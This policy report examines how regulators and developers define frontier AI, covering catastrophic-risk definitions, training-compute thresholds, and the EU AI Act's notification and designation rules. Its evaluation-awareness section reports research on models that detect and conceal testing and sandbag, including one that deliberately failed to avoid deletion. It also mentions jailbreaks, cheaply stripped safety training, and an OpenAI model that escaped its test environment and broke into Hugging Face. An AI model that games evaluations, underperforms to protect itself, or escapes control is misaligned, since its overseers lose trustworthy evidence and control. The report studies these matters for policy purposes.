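California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

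| Harm | US order, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | California, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same four | Same four | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight | No separate threshold |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sabotage by AI systems |
| Mass manipulation | Not named | Yes | Not named | No separate threshold |
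| Very rapid automated research | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although all three governments named them. Mowshowitz called it odd that the company excluded cyber risks from its core threat models. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that a developer has to deal with them in practice.

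The same words can also refer to very different amounts of harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and handles California's definition in separate compliance documents. An incident that killed 60 people could meet California's figure but fall far short of what Anthropic means by the term, or of OpenAI's figure of thousands.

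None of these lists gives discrimination or job loss a separate category. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts biased outputs among the safety risks of frontier AI because they can deepen inequality. If thousands of employers used the same model to screen applicants and it wrongly rejected older people, those applicants could lose billions of dollars in wages. California's definition wouldn't cover this loss, because it isn't damage to property and doesn't come from a single incident. For the same reasons, the definition wouldn't cover the wages lost if a model working as its owners intend replaced a million workers. The EU code mentions discrimination as something to consider when looking for further risks, but not as one of the four risks that developers must always assess.

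Causing many deaths does not by itself meet the definition. A faulty AI system that reads mammograms at many hospitals could miss so many cancers that more than 50 women die, but it would not have helped anyone build a weapon or escaped human control.

There is a decent case for leaving these harms out. A weak model can discriminate in hiring just as a strong one can, so a definition of frontier AI is a poor way to find the models that do. Anderljung and colleagues intended frontier regulation to be only one part of a wider set of policies. Still, a government that relies on such a definition to decide which AI deserves attention will overlook harms that are gradual or spread across many people.

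### Dangerous models that are not general

The definition excludes the protein-design model among the six test systems because it can't do a wide range of tasks. This seems odd if danger is the reason for regulating frontier models, since the model may be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models to more targeted laws because people who build a harmful one intend the harm or can at least foresee it. A general model is harder to regulate this way because its developer may not know what it can do. The paper counts a general model as frontier if someone could adapt it to cause severe harm, even in one narrow field.

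This argument works well for a model built to make pathogens more virulent, but less well for a protein-design model meant for medicine, whose developer may have no harmful purpose and may not have looked for harmful uses. The American order dealt with such models awkwardly. Its main definition required broad training data, but its temporary reporting rule also covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the compute threshold for other models.

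Toh and Jain would go further. They sort AI systems into three tiers of access, and would put a system that specialises in a high-consequence field such as biological design in a higher tier than an equally capable general system. Their proposal also covers the coding agent better than most definitions do, because it rates autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. The top two levels push a system towards the strictest tier even if its underlying model would not belong there.

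Generality can also add to danger by making specialist models easier to use. A protein-design model is of little use to someone who doesn't know which protein to ask for or how to make it in a laboratory. A general model can explain both, and an agent may be able to operate the specialist model for the user. So the protein-design model alone probably doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training, but it could contribute to a system that does.

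### Dangerous models with strong safeguards

If the closed leader could help a novice make a weapon but its safeguards blocked almost every attempt, it would be above the capability threshold but might be below a risk threshold. The American order would have counted it. This seems right for a definition that decides who has safety duties, because if good safeguards took a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have a duty to maintain them. It makes more sense to use capability to decide whether the duties apply, and the remaining risk to decide whether the developer has done enough.

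The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, which is enough to hinder a casual user but not a determined group.

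Sometimes the developer leaves the safeguards off, so nobody has to break them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This matters less than a gap in the main product would, because contractors are not the general public. But a risk estimate made during those eleven months would have been wrong if it assumed that the filters covered all traffic.

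Safeguards are much less effective on open-weight models. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and conclude that a safety evaluation of the released model reveals little about modified versions of it. A small distilled model with published weights raises the same problem if it has kept the dangerous capabilities of its teacher model.

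### When models recognise the test

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

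The figure is striking, but a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. The figure would also be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use, because a model that considered this possibility in every conversation would reach 100% even if it couldn't distinguish tests from real work.

Other evidence suggests that models can at least partly tell tests from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations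 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning would therefore miss most cases.

Whether evaluation awareness changes what models do is less clear. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

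The problem most directly affects tests of what a model chooses to do, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. For tests of what a model *can* do, awareness matters only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness, so tests may provide weaker evidence as capabilities become more dangerous.

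If a model produces a working plan for a weapon, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. Failure is less conclusive, because the model may be incapable, it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Definitions based on measured danger are therefore more likely to miss dangerous models than to include harmless ones, unless developers apply safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

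## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators have used training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide which models to examine more closely. They assume that more compute usually makes a model more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Unlike tests for dangerous abilities, compute can be estimated before the model exists and doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

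### Why regulators count calculations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. Because large training runs are so expensive, developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total number of operations before starting. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as better protection against theft of the weights. The total is a single number, and it doesn't go out of date as a benchmark score does. It is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without weakening the model much, but cutting training compute while keeping the same algorithms produces a weaker model.

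Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. A cloud provider can work it out from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. One Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in a week. In practice they would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

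Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million and for 10²⁶ at about $70 million. These estimates are low because they assume a cheap hourly rate and leave out staff and experiments. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts a run at the 10²⁵ scale in the tens of millions. On either figure, most university laboratories would stay below the threshold without having to apply for an exemption. This protection weakens over time because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

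Training compute is connected to risk in three steps. First, researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss. Second, lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. Third, a more capable model is more useful to people who want to cause harm, and its failures affect more people because more people rely on it. Each of these relationships is imperfect. If the correlation at each step were 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

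### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

Companies were among the early supporters of a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites two proposals from May 2023. OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold for capability, or for resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. A few days later, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first official measure to include one, at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses 10²⁵. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used 10²⁶, as Biden's order had.

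Neither number marks a level at which testers had found danger, and Heim and Koessler stress that nobody knows with much confidence how risky models are at different amounts of compute. The numbers are easier to understand in relation to the models of 2023. GPT-4, released in March of that year, was the first model above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The EU threshold is about half that estimate, so in effect it covers what was then the strongest model. The American threshold was about five times the estimate, so in effect it applied only to the next generation of models.

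Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. By this estimate, no model on the market crossed the American threshold while it was in force, although the order also required companies to report planned or ongoing training.

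### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters active for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

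Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. All 405 billion of its parameters are active for every token, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has a different design, called a mixture of experts. The network has many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time, and training used 14.8 trillion tokens:

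6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Model | Training compute | European line, 10²⁵ | American line of 2023, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above, by a factor of 3.8 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below, at a third of the line | Below |

Llama was trained with more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but V3 scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore have covered Llama but not the model that performed better on those tests. The compute estimate for V3 also depends on *N* counting only active parameters. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place V3 above the European threshold.

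When a developer doesn't publish *N* and *D*, researchers can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ implies that the chips averaged about a third of their top speed, which is normal for large runs.

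Some companies publish neither kind of detail. For many of their models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. A compute figure derived from a model's test scores also can't serve as independent evidence of how capable the model is. Regulators have less of a problem than researchers because they can ask the developer for the real number.

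### Better algorithms and distillation

The formula gives the amount of calculation but doesn't account for how well a developer used it. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needed *C*₀ operations at the start needs only *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The value of *g* is important to the rule, but the existing estimates that Epoch AI cites vary widely, from 1.8 to 5.3.

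GPT-4's training compute exceeded the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by a factor of 2.1. If *g* is 5.3, developers could have matched GPT-4 with fewer than 10²⁵ operations about five months after its release. If *g* is 1.8, it would have taken about fifteen months, roughly until the EU adopted its Act. Stronger models therefore fall below a fixed threshold each year, even if no developer tries to evade it.

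Distillation creates a larger gap between training compute and capability, because the student gets much of its ability from a training run that isn't included in its own compute total. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates 10 billion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. A student with 8 billion parameters then trains on 2 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. Together, these come to about 1% of the EU threshold, even if the teacher's own training took 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Counting the compute used to generate the synthetic text, as a recital in the AI Act recommends, makes little difference.

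Developers can also start from somebody else's model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. Besides using inference heavily, a developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse its components, or expand it into a larger one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

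### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Post-training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also repeat post-training many times on the same model, so recounting for every version would be burdensome. They recognized that the gains could be out of proportion to the compute used, and cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

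Developers have since moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased pre-training compute about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, although Epoch AI's rough estimates imply a factor of only three. OpenAI then retired GPT-4.5. Companies applied much more reinforcement learning to existing models instead of continuing to enlarge pre-training.

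Limited hardware was part of the reason. Transformer reports an estimate that OpenAI would have had to use about half of its roughly 500,000 chips for three months to complete one training run of 10²⁷ operations, nearly fifty times GPT-4's total. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of training compute failing to track capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the smaller run to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Yet GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out in August 2025, so ranking the two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order. This comparison covers only the final training run, however. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so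 GPT-5 wasn't cheap to develop.

Reinforcement learning can't substitute for other compute indefinitely. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that a developer typically has to increase reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Companies could make increases that large only because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning begins at 0.01% of pre-training compute, a thousandfold increase adds just 10% to the total, which hardly affects whether a model crosses a threshold. The next tenfold increase makes it as large as pre-training, and a rule that counts only pre-training then misses half the training compute. Heim and Koessler's recommendation was sensible in 2024, but their main reason for it no longer holds once post-training is this large.

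### Inference compute

If Ord is right, further gains from reasoning will depend mostly on inference compute, which training compute thresholds do not measure. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might reach the same level by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers and choosing the best.

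Extra inference compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point, so a large budget alone can't turn a small model into a leading one. Performance often stops improving beyond some amount of inference, and getting past that plateau takes researchers considerable work. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

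One response is to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes an admittedly imperfect measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = *a* log₁₀(training FLOP) + *b* log₁₀(inference FLOP)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in inference counts for as much as a tenfold increase in training. DeepSeek-V3 with a hundred times its normal inference would then count as a model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. These weights are invented, and real ones would differ between tasks, because long reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts.

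Ord's deeper objection is that the result would depend on how someone uses the model. The same model could fall below the threshold for a student who asks short questions and above it for a company that runs it for days on one problem. The developer wouldn't know the figure before release, so the rule would lose the main advantage of counting compute. Ord also considers adding a lower training threshold alongside 10²⁶. That would help only if regulators could tell which smaller models gain most from extra inference.

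### A first filter or a poor guide to risk

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024, thinks these problems undermine the approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and keeps changing, so a threshold written into law today will soon correspond to a different level of risk. Hooker also objects that thresholds overlook how much more users can get out of a model after it has been trained.

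Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they disagree with Hooker about what existing rules use it for. In their view, regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter to identify which models to examine. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. The less accurate the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. The EU already uses a threshold this way in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though one additional user does not make a platform dangerous.

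Compute can misrank models, but this matters less if crossing a threshold mostly leads to reporting and testing. GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5 by training compute, but both were almost certainly above the European threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so a European regulator would have looked at both. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time and money. A dangerous model below it is a worse problem, because the threshold gives regulators no reason to test it. DeepSeek-V3 illustrates this risk, since it became the basis of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 even though its pre-training used only a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

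Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. The first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the same year as their paper. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major frontier AI law or draft assumed that bigger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. If that stopped being true, regulators could no longer find the important developers by watching who bought the most chips, and more companies might reach the frontier by other routes.

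The objection to thresholds requires only that methods other than pre-training can add a lot of capability, even if pre-training is still improving. Caputo cited reports that pre-training was running into limits, partly because developers were short of good data. Those reports now look too pessimistic, since OpenAI's pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Ansari (September 2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability false at the frontier. But Ansari still wants to keep thresholds as a "pre-screen", with separate controls on how people use the finished model. This is close to Heim and Koessler's view of what thresholds are for, probably because nobody has found another measure that tracks capability this well and that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify.

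For the six test systems, the filter works best at the extremes. The closed leader is almost certainly above 10²⁵, and the mammography reader is far below it. The open-weight model could be on either side, since Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fell on opposite sides. The distilled model will usually be below the threshold even if it has kept dangerous abilities. The coding agent has no training compute of its own when its builder only adds tools to a purchased model. The protein-design model is probably below the threshold too, since Epoch AI looked for biological models above 10²⁵ and found none. Heim and Koessler would leave dangerous specialist models to other rules.

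### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's latest itemised list, from mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To find them, its researchers reviewed releases from companies with enough chips to train such a model, searched leaderboards for high scores, and checked popular downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted each base model once, so the many modified versions of Llama 3.1 405B aren't counted separately. Three of the 33 generate video, and nearly all the others are language models.

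The count is approximate. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and six are within 20% of the 10²⁵ threshold. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they had crossed it. The list is also dated. Developers announced about two models above the threshold each month in 2024, and if they kept up that pace, the total would have roughly doubled by the end of 2026.

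The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Only two models exceeded the earlier milestone of 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*.

Epoch AI's projection of May 2025, which Maldonado cited in arguing for a moving threshold, has about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The method has several steps:

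1. Project the largest training run in each year from spending on hardware, operations per dollar and the length of runs. In the median scenario, this run grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Use the pattern from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how other models are spread below the largest one.
3. Project the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18% annually in the median scenario.
4. Draw that many models at random from the projected spread and count those above the line.

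The median scenario projects 235 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which spending levels off and only a few developers stay near the front, projects 61. An aggressive one, which includes a hardware cluster worth about $1 trillion, projects 528. In all three, the number grows mostly because 10²⁶ FLOP becomes an ordinary amount of compute. The projection leaves out models that aren't notable and counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so a regulator who included every version would count many more.

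*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold. It projects total AI training compute and divides it among runs of different sizes, based on past patterns. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's median reaches about the same number roughly a year earlier, but in both forecasts more models cross the threshold each year than the year before.

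Heim and Koessler's approach depends on someone having time to examine the models above the compute threshold, which gets harder when dozens of new models exceed it each year.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

Regulators could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If a rule covered every model within a factor of ten of that record, GovAI's median forecast is that it would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario is similar, with 11 notable models in that range in 2030, but its aggressive scenario has 56.

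The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a 2026 Epoch AI summary. If a frontier model had to use at least one-tenth as much compute as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a model that sets the record will lose its frontier status after about seventeen months, unless the rule fixes each model's status on its release date.

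The choice of one-tenth is arbitrary, as is any cut-off by rank. Epoch AI has applied its frontier label at different times to the top ten and the top five models by training compute. As with other relative definitions, a developer can't be sure in advance whether the rule will apply, and competitors may keep the size of their training runs secret.

A more serious problem is that a threshold set relative to the largest training run rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose that each year the largest run grows fivefold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. After two years, the threshold is 25 times higher, and a developer can reproduce a dangerous ability with a ninth of the original compute. If a model with that ability was exactly at the threshold at the start, a new model with the same ability would need only 1/225 of the compute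 at which the threshold is now set.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. It could be lowered if algorithms improve, and raised if the covered models prove fairly harmless or the burden on small developers grows. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. A threshold tied to the largest training run does not adjust for any of these factors, and it rises whenever one company trains a bigger model.

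## How laws and bills set their scope

The European Union and several American states use a compute threshold to decide which models need the most oversight, but its legal effect differs. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable. The developer can contest that presumption, and officials can also classify a model below the threshold as one of the most capable. The American laws define the models they cover mostly by the threshold.

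### The EU's two classes of model

The AI Act puts duties on two classes of model, the second a subset of the first. The first is general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily check a model against those words, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

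The Commission allows for its test being wrong in either direction. One of its examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. The model generates text and is well above the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under their own name. As basic duties, providers must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties, but only if the licence is really open, which rules out licences that require special permission above a certain number of users.

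The smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", is the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of models in this class must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The exemption for open-source providers does not apply to these models.

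### Notification and rebuttal

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, or after learning that it will. Providers often know before the model crosses the threshold, since they allocate chips well in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins.

This count excludes most of the compute behind distilled models. According to the European Commission, a provider must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. The distilled student described earlier, at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would barely qualify as a general-purpose model and would be far below the systemic-risk threshold.

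With its notification, a provider can argue that its model should not be in the class. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. All the duties apply until the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

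The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument that a model poses no systemic risk. It reasons that the risk is still there and the provider has to keep managing it.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A company that trained a new model today with the compute and abilities of Llama 3.1 405B, which was above the threshold in 2024, would have to notify the Commission, but it could probably show that the leading models are now far more capable. The rebuttal procedure therefore reduces over-inclusion as the field advances. It also has the main weakness of relative definitions, because the new model could be excluded even though it would be no safer than Llama was.

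### Designation and the test of business reach

The Commission can also designate a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider:

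- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences
- benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU's internal market
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Although the law is about risk, this test is economic. It depends on how many businesses can use the model, so a model for writing invoices could meet it as easily as one that could help make a weapon.

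Including reach makes sense because a fault in a model that ten thousand firms depend on can disrupt all of them at once, and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on the market as well as on public safety. But the presumption concerns only one of seven criteria, so passing 10,000 users doesn't by itself put a model in the class. The test also works poorly for open-weight models, because a firm that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers may never register with anyone.

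Designation could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which fell below the threshold, because the Commission could have considered its high benchmark scores and large parameter count.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to business confidentiality (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how designation works but does not name a designated model.

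### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many firms adapt models that other companies made. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

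A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the modification alone would have to exceed the systemic-risk threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

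Fine-tuning uses so little compute that this rule currently applies to almost no one. The Commission acknowledges this and calls the rule forward-looking. A firm covered by the rule has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed under the Act to have it too, and the firm takes on the full set of duties.

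The one-third rule protects small firms well, but it rests on the assumption that large changes in risk need a lot of compute. Researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2. Someone who did the same to a leading open-weight model and published the result would not become the provider of the modified model under the rule.

The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells them under new names. Developers therefore don't have to restart their paperwork with each release. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, so a product released in late 2026 may still benefit from this transition period if it descends from one of those models.

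### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. A company that keeps a strong model in-house may therefore have no duties for it. However, the Commission counts internal use as market release if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

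In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, uses the case to argue that the EU's AI Act has a structural gap. OpenAI had not put the model on the market, so it is debatable whether the Act's safety duties applied. The Commission's guidelines give some support for applying them, since they start a model's "lifecycle" at pre-training and call for providers to manage systemic risk throughout it. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

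The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has begun to use them. It can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than thirty recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

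### The dispute over 10²⁵

The EU threshold was still 10²⁵, unchanged since 2024, in the law's latest consolidated text as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). Amendments that took effect that day changed many other parts of the Act but not the threshold. The European Commission's undated *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

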